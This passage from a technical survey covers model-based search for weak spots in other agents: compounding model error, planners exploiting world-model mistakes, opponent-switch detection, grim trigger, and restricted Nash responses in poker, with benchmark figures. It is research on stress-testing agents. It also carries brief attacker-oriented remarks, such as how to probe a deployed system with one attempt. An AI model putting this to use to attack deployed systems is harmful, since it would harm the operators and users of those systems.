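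The two model errors have almost the same weight, and both terms grow with rollout length. The last term shrinks as rollouts get longer, because they depend less on data from the old policy. Suppose the rules are known ($\epsilon_E = 0$), $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_S = 0.1$. The bound is then lowest with 16-step rollouts if the agent model's error is 0.02, and with single-step rollouts if it is 0.1.

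The bound has limited use because $\epsilon_T$ is the agent model's error in its worst state, however rare that state is. The one-round model of Tit for Two Tats, trained on data with 5% defections, predicts a 95% chance of cooperation after two consecutive defections, when the target always retaliates. Its $\epsilon_T$ is therefore 0.95, although it rarely mispredicts the target's next move in the recorded rounds. With this error, the bound exceeds the largest possible return for rollouts of five steps or more.

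Zhang and colleagues' method, AORPO, handles several other agents whose models differ in quality. For agent $j$, the rollout uses the learned model for the first

$$n_j = \left\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_{i}\epsilon_{i}}{\epsilon_j} \right\rfloor$$

steps, where $\epsilon_j$ is that model's measured error. After that, AORPO sends the simulated state to the real agent and uses its actual reply. With $k = 10$ and errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the three models supply 10, 5 and 2 steps. With only one target, the rule always gives $k$ and never consults the real agent, so a developer would need a fixed error threshold instead.

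In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, AORPO performed as well as a version that always queried the real agents, while making fewer queries. Using only the learned models hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse order, using real replies first and models afterwards. This reduced the error that accumulated in long rollouts, but the policies learned more slowly. They suggest that the simulated states are odd by the end of a rollout, and that real replies at least show how the other agents would act in them.

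In three competitive tasks, AORPO relied entirely on its models of its adversaries. The table shows the agent's reward minus that of its adversaries, which were trained with the model-free method MASAC.

| Task | Agent trained with MASAC | Agent trained with AORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-away | −6.68 | −6.28 |
| Physical deception | 19.64 | 32.49 |
| Predator and prey | −74.93 | −25.69 |

AORPO did better in all three, though only slightly in the first. It also learns an environment model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling the rivals.

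### The planner picks out the model's mistakes

Even errors that average to zero can mislead a search that compares enough plans. Suppose an agent considers many plans, none of which improves on what it already earns. The model's estimate of each plan's gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate.

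| Plans compared | Average predicted gain of the chosen plan | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0 |

A plan that really gains 2 points ranks first 66% of the time when added to ten worthless plans, but only 12% of the time when added to 1,000. Simulating each plan more times doesn't help, because the model's error is the same in every rollout.

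In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a learned model had to make a robot arm move a cube. The model wrongly predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even after some grasps that missed it, and the planner came to rely on those grasps. Better search can't fix this, because the plan is good inside the model. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool a classifier.

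*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Suppose an agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, and that neither the model nor reality makes all policies equally good. The paper proves that the model is then exploitable unless its ranking of all policies exactly matches their true ranking. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

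A wrong ranking may be harmless if the policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore asks how far ahead an agent can plan before the model and reality can disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ points each, in opposite directions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the answer is an effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

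where $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To extend it to 100 steps, the error would have to fall to about 0.0001. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many models will do better, but it shows how quickly longer plans demand more accuracy.

### Little data where the weak spots are

A competent target rarely encounters situations where it fails, so records of its behavior contain few of them. A model trained on these records tends to predict success where the target would fail.

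Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested for this bias in video world models, which are environment models that predict camera images. They kept the scene the same but changed the robot's actions so that the task should fail, for instance by loosening its grip or releasing an object early. They scored how often the predicted video showed the failure. The 2-billion-parameter version of a model called DreamDojo scored 48.7 out of 100. After further training on mostly successful demonstrations, its task completion with normal actions rose from 14 to 92, but its score for showing failures fell to 23.1. The 14-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring 12.8 both before and after this training.

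*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) ran real robot policies inside seven learned world models and compared the results with a conventional simulator. It used 60 pairs of similar scenes, such as the same object in two positions, chosen because a policy's success rate differed sharply between them. The world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). Choosing pairs with large differences makes understatement more likely, but the models' average errors ranged from 46 to 72 percentage points. Repeating the tests in the simulator reproduced the differences to within 2 points on average.

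In one case, a policy succeeded every time with a bottle turned to −60 degrees and failed every time at −80 degrees. Four models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points.

A model that predicts overall success rates accurately may still predict failures poorly. The model that best predicted how success rates varied between policies had a correlation of 0.60 on that measure, but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which the policies failed.

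These tests used real policies in a learned environment, but models of agents can have the same bias, as the one-round model of Tit for Two Tats does. For a developer looking for failures, the same model can make optimistic errors that hide real weak spots and pessimistic errors that the search picks out and reports as weak spots that don't exist.

The members of an ensemble can share a design flaw as well as gaps in their data. Five one-round models trained on the same long record all learn that defection leads to retaliation 5% of the time. Their predictions after two defections agree but are all wrong, and more data of the same kind only makes them agree more closely.

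### Noise and ignorance

A model can also predict badly because the outcome is random. An agent that seeks out its own prediction errors may then spend all its time watching something it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the standard example of a television showing static.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. A target that chooses its moves at random creates aleatoric uncertainty, as a noisy television does. Even a perfect model of the rock-paper-scissors player that chooses rock half the time has an average loss of 1.04. An exploration bonus equal to the loss would therefore keep averaging 1.04 per round after the agent has nothing left to learn.

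Hou and colleagues instead reward the agent for improvement in its model. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is

$$r^i = (\text{expected error before the update}) - (\text{error now})$$

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Under their assumptions, the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In image, maze and Atari environments with added noise, their agent did better than existing curiosity methods, including exploring more of the maze.

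The same idea works with the losses used here. Learning the rock-paper-scissors player's habits lowers the loss by 0.06, from 1.10 to 1.04. Learning that Tit for Two Tats always retaliates after two defections lowers the loss for that situation from 0.69, the loss of a coin-flip prediction, to 0. The bonus is therefore larger for the second discovery, even though the error for the rock-paper-scissors player is always larger once training is under way.

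Learning progress can also fail as a bonus when the model's input is missing information. Tit for Two Tats retaliates after two defections in a row, so the one-round model can't reliably predict its retaliation. Once the model stops improving, the bonus disappears, and the agent treats the retaliation as noise, although it could have learned the pattern given two rounds of input.

### Short rollouts

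The usual response to accumulated error is to keep rollouts short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns in a task where a two-jointed arm swings itself upright. It attributes this to a short planning horizon and to replanning after every real step, which corrects earlier errors.

A short rollout has to estimate the reward that comes after it ends, however. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimated return is

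$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_j + \gamma^H \hat Q$$

where $\hat r_j$ are the simulated rewards and $\hat Q$ is a network's estimate of everything afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in $\hat Q$ keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that this second source of error can be worse than the first. Their agent, NEUBAY, learns from a fixed set of recorded data and regularly uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated future rewards. NEUBAY was competitive with leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. It ends a rollout when disagreement among the models in its ensemble passes a threshold, which makes rollouts shorter in unfamiliar situations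 but doesn't catch errors that the models agree on.

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer rollouts produced better robot policies within the range it tested. It suggests that longer rollouts reach a success more often and so give the learner something to learn from. Rollout length matters for the same reason in a search for weak spots. If the target makes a mistake that loses the game ten moves later, a five-move rollout won't reveal it unless the estimate at the end of the rollout already reflects the loss. KataGo's own network would be a poor source for that estimate because it misjudges the rings.

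### Penalties for uncertainty

Another common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward in unfamiliar situations. The agent maximises $\hat r - \lambda U$, where $U$ is the ensemble's disagreement and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty discourages plans that look good only because the model's predictions are unreliable there.

Ni and colleagues show the drawback of penalizing uncertainty in a game with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the data include no plays of the other. The ensemble was about ten times as uncertain about the unseen machine, so an agent with a large enough penalty never tried it, however good it was. An agent without the penalty tried it briefly and then kept playing whichever machine was better. This agent earned slightly less than the penalized one when the unseen machine was worse and much more when it was better.

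A strong penalty steers the search away from undiscovered weak spots outside the model's data. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, likewise criticises penalties, ensembles and short rollouts for giving up improvements outside that data. Milder methods keep plans near familiar behaviour without forbidding other behaviour. BRExIt, for example, uses its opponent model only as a prior. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that sampling candidate plans close to a robot's usual actions reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it.

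How to treat the model's uncertainty depends on the consequences of a mistake. An attacker with one attempt against a deployed system should penalise uncertainty, while a developer who can keep testing is better off rewarding it with an exploration bonus.

### Fresh data from the target

Running the planner's highest-ranked plan against the real target collects data where the planner has been relying on the model. Suppose the target plays Tit for Two Tats, and a model with two rounds of memory predicts that it will always cooperate because the training data contain no retaliation. The planner then chooses to defect every time. The target retaliates by the third round, and after the model is retrained on that data, the planner can use it to find the plan of alternating between defection and cooperation.

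In the robot arm and cube experiment, the researchers collected the trained planner's real attempts, including its failures, and used them to retrain both the model and the planner. Success rose from 66.6% to 84.8% in the weakest of four settings and from 92.7% to 95.0% in the strongest. False grasps also became much rarer. However, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* does not establish when the planner will find new errors to exploit.

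New data can't fix a model that lacks the necessary inputs. A plan made with the one-round model only switches between constant defection and steady cooperation as the data change.

More varied data from the start can also help. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on a robot's unsupervised play and used it to predict the success rates of 18 policies. The predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.88. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added failed attempts to the usual successful demonstrations and also trained its model to match the course of whole episodes. Given one recorded attempt that succeeded and one that failed, the model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 71% without the whole-episode training.

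*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training a model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully. The average error in predicted success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The baseline's errors had been largest for policies with low success rates, because it often showed failed grasps as successful.

### Confirming predicted failures

The most reliable way to check a predicted failure is to run the real target. In the example with 1,000 worthless plans and one good one, testing only the top plan finds the good one 12% of the time, testing the top 20 finds it about 48% of the time, and testing the top 100 about 76%. This is why DreamTest can work with rough imagined episodes.

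One run may not be enough to check a predicted failure if the target or the environment is partly random. A target that fails from a given start 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row 33% of the time. A confirmed failure may also duplicate one already in the training log. On the driving task, most of the confirmed failures from DreamTest's genetic algorithm were duplicates of this kind.

Confirmation removes false alarms, but it can't find a weak spot that the model misses. Five of the seven world models would have given a developer no warning about a bottle angle of −80 degrees, where the policy always fails. A developer who used one of those five to choose test angles would confirm any failures found at other angles and might never try −80 degrees.

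Running some tests in randomly chosen situations gives every weak spot a chance of being found, even if the model rates it as safe. If 300 of these random runs all pass, the developer can also be 95% confident that the target fails less than 1% of the time. Ruling out much rarer failures this way takes too many runs, as it did for the simulated humanoid.

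## When the other agent changes or reacts

Even a model that predicts the target perfectly can become inaccurate, because developers retrain their agents, people change tactics, and some agents learn while they play. New data can correct the model, but only if the searching agent still visits the situations where the target now behaves differently.

### A switch that goes unnoticed

Suppose a target in the repeated prisoner's dilemma always defects. The searching agent learns to defect too, which is the best response, and both earn 1 point a round. Then the target switches to Tit for Tat. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that the agent won't notice, because Tit for Tat also answers defection with defection. The agent's model keeps predicting every move correctly, although mutual cooperation would now earn the agent 3 points a round.

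The agent would lose little by cooperating once every 50 rounds to check whether the target has switched. If the target still always defects, the agent earns 0 instead of 1 in that round, an average loss of 0.02 points a round. If the target has switched, it cooperates in the next round, and the agent can then earn 2 points a round more than before.

Regret, a common performance measure, also hides the problem. It compares what a learner earned with what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. After 100 rounds of mutual defection, the agent has 100 points. Cooperating against the same 100 defections would have earned 0, so its regret is zero. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, Tit for Tat would have cooperated in return, and the agent would have earned 297. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes another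 measure, Repeated Policy Regret, for opponents that respond to the history of play.

Learning a new model at regular intervals isn't enough either. MDP-CL, an earlier method from the same research group, does this and compares each new model with the old one, but it misses this switch because it learned both models from rounds in which both players defected.

### Records that expire

R-max, described earlier, permanently treats its record of an action as accurate once it has tried the action often enough. R-max#, a version by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, deletes the record for an action in a given state if $\tau$ rounds pass without an update. It then treats the action as untried and makes a new plan. Against the constant defector, the record for cooperation is eventually deleted, so the agent tries cooperating again and can discover whether the target has switched to Tit for Tat.

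The choice of $\tau$ involves a trade-off between losing fewer points to exploration and responding quickly to a change. In one test, the target switched from constant defection to Tit for Tat at round 100. With $\tau = 5$, the agent explored almost continuously, so it lost points before the switch but responded immediately afterwards. With $\tau = 35$, it lost fewer points before the switch but took longer to respond. Plain R-max kept defecting to the end.

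R-max# also has a theoretical guarantee. Let $C$ be the number of steps that R-max needs to learn the game with high probability. If $\tau = 2C$ and the target keeps each strategy for at least $4C$ steps, R-max# will probably relearn the game after each switch and play almost optimally. But $C$ includes the very large constants from the original R-max proof, so in practice someone has to tune $\tau$. The proof also assumes that the agent can always relearn every state and action within a limited time, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues admit that this may not hold.

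*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) removes the need to tune a reset time. Its algorithm restarts a simpler learner in blocks, and its guarantee adjusts to the number of times the opponent switches policy.

### Scheduled checks and random checks

Epsilon-greedy exploration also revisits old situations, as long as epsilon stays above zero. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested both kinds of check in a negotiation game, where a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for an item worth 10 to the buyer. At first the seller insists on 8, so the buyer gains 2. Later the seller becomes willing to accept 6, but only from the third turn of a negotiation. The buyer would gain almost 4 from that deal. A buyer that always opens with 8 buys the item immediately and never discovers the change.

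MDP-CL averaged 1.726 per negotiation without any checks. Adding epsilon-greedy exploration at a constant rate raised this to 1.801 at the best epsilon, 0.4, but lowered it to 1.385 at an epsilon of 0.9. In another test, R-max# averaged 2.164 with a reset time of 100, which coincided with the seller's switch. With a reset time of 20, it averaged 1.101, below the 1.786 of plain R-max. Only reset times from 80 to 120 gave a significant improvement.

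The 2.164 and the 1.801 aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different underlying learners and apparently different numbers of negotiations. A third test ran the methods in the same setting, with 500 negotiations and a seller that switched among four strategies at random times. The table shows those results and ones from the prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent had a 1% chance each round of redrawing its strategy from three candidates.

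| Method | Checks for changes | Negotiation | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows of every switch | Not needed | 2.70 | 2.33 |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL | Scheduled | 1.95 | 2.09 |
| R-max# | Scheduled | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| MDP-CL with random exploration | Random | 1.73 | 2.05 |
| WoLF-PHC, a model-free learner | Random, epsilon of 0.2 | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| MDP-CL | None | 1.70 | 1.84 |
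| R-max | None | 1.67 | Not tested |

Scheduled checks did better in the negotiation, but in the prisoner's dilemma R-max# did worse than MDP-CL with no checks. The size of the games may explain this. The prisoner's dilemma has only 8 combinations of state and action here, so random moves soon revisit them all, whereas the negotiation has 169. R-max# also loses reward by relearning on schedule when nothing has changed. The combined method came first in both games, though its lead over random exploration in the prisoner's dilemma wasn't significant at this switching rate. The prisoner's dilemma scores use the best settings found for each method, which a searcher facing an unknown target wouldn't have.

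Even a real switch may not be worth detecting. Some opponents mixed Tit for Tat with Pavlov, another cooperative strategy, and changed the proportions halfway through the game, but the best response stayed the same. In one of these cases, plain R-max averaged 2.91 a round and R-max# at most 2.75.

### Relearning with too little memory

A small model helps an agent that keeps relearning. In another test, the opponent played Tit for Two Tats for the first half of a 500-round game and Tit for Tat for the second half. With a reset time of 250, R-max# averaged 2.86 a round when it remembered one round of play and 2.58 when it remembered two, because the larger model took longer to learn.

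One round of memory is enough to alternate between defecting and cooperating, since the agent only has to know its own last move. But the one-round model described earlier, trained on random defections, never favoured alternating. R-max# can do better because it keeps a separate record for each move it could make next. If it has mostly tried cooperating after a single defection, the record for cooperating correctly shows the target cooperating too.

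When the opponent started with Tit for Three Tats instead, the order reversed: the agent with two rounds of memory scored 2.83, and the agent with one scored 2.73. The best response to this opponent is to defect twice and then cooperate. An agent with one round of memory can't do this reliably, so it alternated between defecting and cooperating.

### A test that does lasting harm

All the targets so far forgive. A player called grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects once, and then defects forever.

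Suppose 100 rounds remain. Steady cooperation with grim trigger earns 300. If the searching agent runs the test defection from earlier, it earns 4, then 0 while it cooperates to watch the reply, and then at most 1 in each of the other 98 rounds. The total is at most 102, which is 198 less than steady cooperation. If the target instead plays Tit for Two Tats, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 350, only 50 more than steady cooperation.

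If the target plays either Tit for Two Tats or grim trigger, the test raises the expected return only when the probability of Tit for Two Tats is above 80%. If the alternative is Tit for Tat instead of grim trigger, that probability only has to be above 4%. If the chance of Tit for Two Tats is 10% and the target otherwise most likely plays Tit for Tat, even a 1.7% chance of grim trigger means the test lowers the expected return.

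Epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't account for this risk. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, an agent trying to cooperate has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a random defection. R-max# isn't safe either, because its optimism leads it to defect early. It then keeps testing whether the target will cooperate again, but the target never does.

No learner can play well against every such opponent. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, compare grim trigger with a player that always cooperates. The two behave identically until their opponent defects. The best response to the unconditional cooperator is constant defection, so a learner must defect to play well against it, but defecting against grim trigger ends its cooperation for good.

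Much like R-max, Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm is optimistic about histories it hasn't seen. It converges to the best response if every situation stays reachable. Otherwise, it either keeps learning or settles on the best response to the part of the target's strategy it has learned. Against grim trigger, it could learn how best to play against an opponent it has already provoked.

The solution is to restart. Chakraborty and Stone consider a learner that meets a series of opponents from the same population, such as bidders in successive auctions. The learner loses the first match but uses what it learned in the next. A developer who can reset the simulator, including the target's memory, loses only one episode. Someone probing a deployed service that blocks an account after one suspicious request may be unable to try again.

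### When testing teaches the target

A target that learns can change its own rule, unlike grim trigger, which reacts by a fixed one. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) call this the moving-target problem in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* and sort the ways of handling it by sophistication. A learner can ignore the change, forget old data, prepare responses to a set of known opponents, learn models of new ones, or reason about what the opponent believes about the learner. Dewey and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking frozen copies of their Liar's Poker agent.

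Without a frozen copy, the target can learn from every test of its weaknesses. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies a player who tries out strategies in practice games and then selects one for the next game. The opponent watches all the practice games and may repair its weaknesses. The player wants a strategy whose chance of winning the next game is still at least $q$, and accepts a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of selecting one whose chance has fallen below $q$.

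A long record of wins doesn't show that an opponent's weakness will last. Suppose a strategy beats one opponent 80% of the time indefinitely, and beats another 80% of the time for 50 games and 20% of the time after that. The first 50 results look the same in both cases. Another practice game could reveal that the opponent has fixed its weakness, but it would also give the opponent another chance to fix it.

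If the player decides when to stop from the game record alone, the opponent can predict the decision and repair the weakness just beforehand. Lyu and Xu prove that the stopping time must depend on private randomness. Their method, SPAR, keeps a score that rises by at most $\varepsilon$ per game as evidence for the strategy accumulates. It stops when the score reaches a secret threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. After a repair, the score rises by at most another $\varepsilon$ on average, so the chance of a wrong selection stays within the limit.

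This protection takes many games. If the strategy's chance of winning starts $\Delta$ above $q$, the number of practice games needed is proportional to

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}.$$

Against an opponent that is certain not to change, the number of games needed to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, rather than $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore doubles the number of games against a fixed opponent, but multiplies it by ten when the opponent might adapt.

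The weakness also has to last that long. With $q = 0.6$, $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives 120 games, up to a constant factor. The strategy's chance of winning must then fall by no more than about 0.17 percentage points a game. No method can guarantee a reliable choice against targets that may fix the weakness much faster than that.

### Exploiting how a target learns

A searching agent can also exploit the way the other agent learns. Many learning algorithms, however, are "no-regret", meaning that over a long match they do almost as well per round as the best single action in hindsight. Against such an algorithm in a zero-sum game, the searching agent's total winnings above the value of the game must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average advantage shrinks towards zero.

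*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses penalty kicks to illustrate how an agent can still exploit an opponent that adapts. The goalkeeper favours the side that would have worked better against past kicks. A kicker who knows this update rule can alternate sides and gain from the goalkeeper's adjustments. Under suitable conditions, with a standard learning rate, the kicker's total advantage over $T$ kicks grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If it were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the advantage would be 10 over 100 kicks and 100 over 10,000, so the average would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per kick.

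Under similar conditions, a kicker who sticks to one fixed strategy gains only a limited total, however long the match lasts. Noise in the goalkeeper's records doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation. The weak spot in such a target is its update rule, and a search for a single strategy that always wins will miss it.

Outside zero-sum games, the winnings can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents to steer another agent's learning to their advantage. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, opponents that started by defecting needed cooperative incentives for longer before the trained agent could exploit them. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game like the penalty kick, the opponent's starting policy made no difference.

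### Exploiting a target without becoming exploitable

A searching agent that specialises against one target usually becomes exploitable itself. Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round against the rock-paper-scissors player that chooses rock half the time, but it loses every round if that player switches to scissors.

A restricted Nash response limits this risk. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) assume that the opponent follows the agent's model of it with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to choose the best reply to the agent. In the version described by *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), a random draw at the start of the game decides which case applies, and only the opponent sees the result. The agent plays an equilibrium strategy for this modified game, which means that it ignores the model when $p = 0$ and plays a best response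 to the model when $p = 1$.

In rock-paper-scissors, there are only three cases:

| Trust in the model | Agent's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ below 2/3 | All three moves equally often | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| $p$ above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy gives up a third of the gain and removes two thirds of the risk. Johanson and colleagues prove that any strategy that wins more against the model also has a larger worst-case loss.

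A general bound follows from the fact that the agent could always fall back on its ordinary equilibrium strategy. In the modified game, its expected gain from the model must therefore at least cover its expected loss to a free opponent:

$$p \times \text{gain} \;\ge\; (1-p) \times \text{worst-case loss}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the possible loss is never larger than the gain and is often much smaller. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version in Leduc poker and found that the loss rarely reached a tenth of the gain at this setting. Against nearly optimal opponents, however, the approximation sometimes broke the bound.

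Johanson and colleagues tested their method in two-player Texas hold'em against eight programs, including A60, a weak program with large faults. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the other seven | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
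| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

Against A60, the restricted response won about a quarter as much as the best response but six times as much as the equilibrium strategy.

A developer who attacks a target only in a simulator doesn't need this protection, because nobody there is trying to exploit the searching agent. Restricted responses may still be useful, because what they find is more likely to work on the target's next version. For example, two of the poker programs differed only in how long their equilibrium calculation had run. A best response to the first won 75 against the second, while a best response to the second won 106 against it. The corresponding figures for restricted responses were 105 and 111.

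The agent can also limit its risk over the whole match. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* summarises a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm, under which the agent risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

### Checking the response before playing it

$p$ is hard to choose in advance because the same value can be safe against one model and risky against another. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a limit on exploitability instead. Their agent starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in a few broad classes of situation. When a frequency clearly differs from its equilibrium value, the agent adds a cautious estimate of the difference to its model and computes restricted responses at several values of $p$. It then calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from each complete strategy and plays only strategies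 within the limit. The agent may win less if its model is wrong, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

They tested the method on 24 opponents in Leduc poker, with 800 hands per match and a limit of 0.15 chips a hand.

| Strategy | Average gain per hand late in the match | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, with the opponent's policy known | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the learned model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
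| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.15 |

The checked strategy won almost as much as the simple mixture and was far less exploitable. Another opponent played badly at first as a trap, then switched to a best response against the agent. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

The drawback is that the agent needs a lot of evidence before it departs from equilibrium play. Confirming that an opponent makes some move 28% of the time instead of 10% takes around 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match supplied only tens of observations for each class of situation. Among 12 opponents with small errors spread across many situations, the method departed from equilibrium play against one after 800 hands and against seven after 5,000.

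The method did worse against rare weak spots. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made isolated blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips a hand. The method won nothing from them in 800 hands because the blunders came in a situation that rarely arose. Unlike the exploration methods described earlier, it doesn't steer play towards situations where it lacks data.

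The exact check also works only in games small enough for a computer to search completely. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, developed a substitute that works with neural-network policies. Their agent trains against a learned model of its opponent. The model imitates ten recorded episodes of the opponent's play, but a penalty keeps it close to a varied group of opponents from earlier training. The model also keeps learning to beat the agent, which exposes weaknesses that the agent can then correct.

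Shen and How used simulated robots whose joints are divided between two agents, one trying to move forward and the other backward. They measured adaptation against the recorded opponent, and robustness against a second opponent that kept learning to exploit the agent. The score of an agent trained only against the varied group is defined as 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness, and the score of an agent trained directly against the recorded opponent is defined as 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness.

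| Opponent model | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without the penalty | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |

The penalty reduced the agent's adaptation by about a quarter, but without it the agent was even easier to exploit than one trained directly against the first opponent. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Shen and How chose the method's settings using results against the same two opponents. Unlike Li and Huang's check, the penalty provides no guarantee against an opponent that finds a different line of attack.
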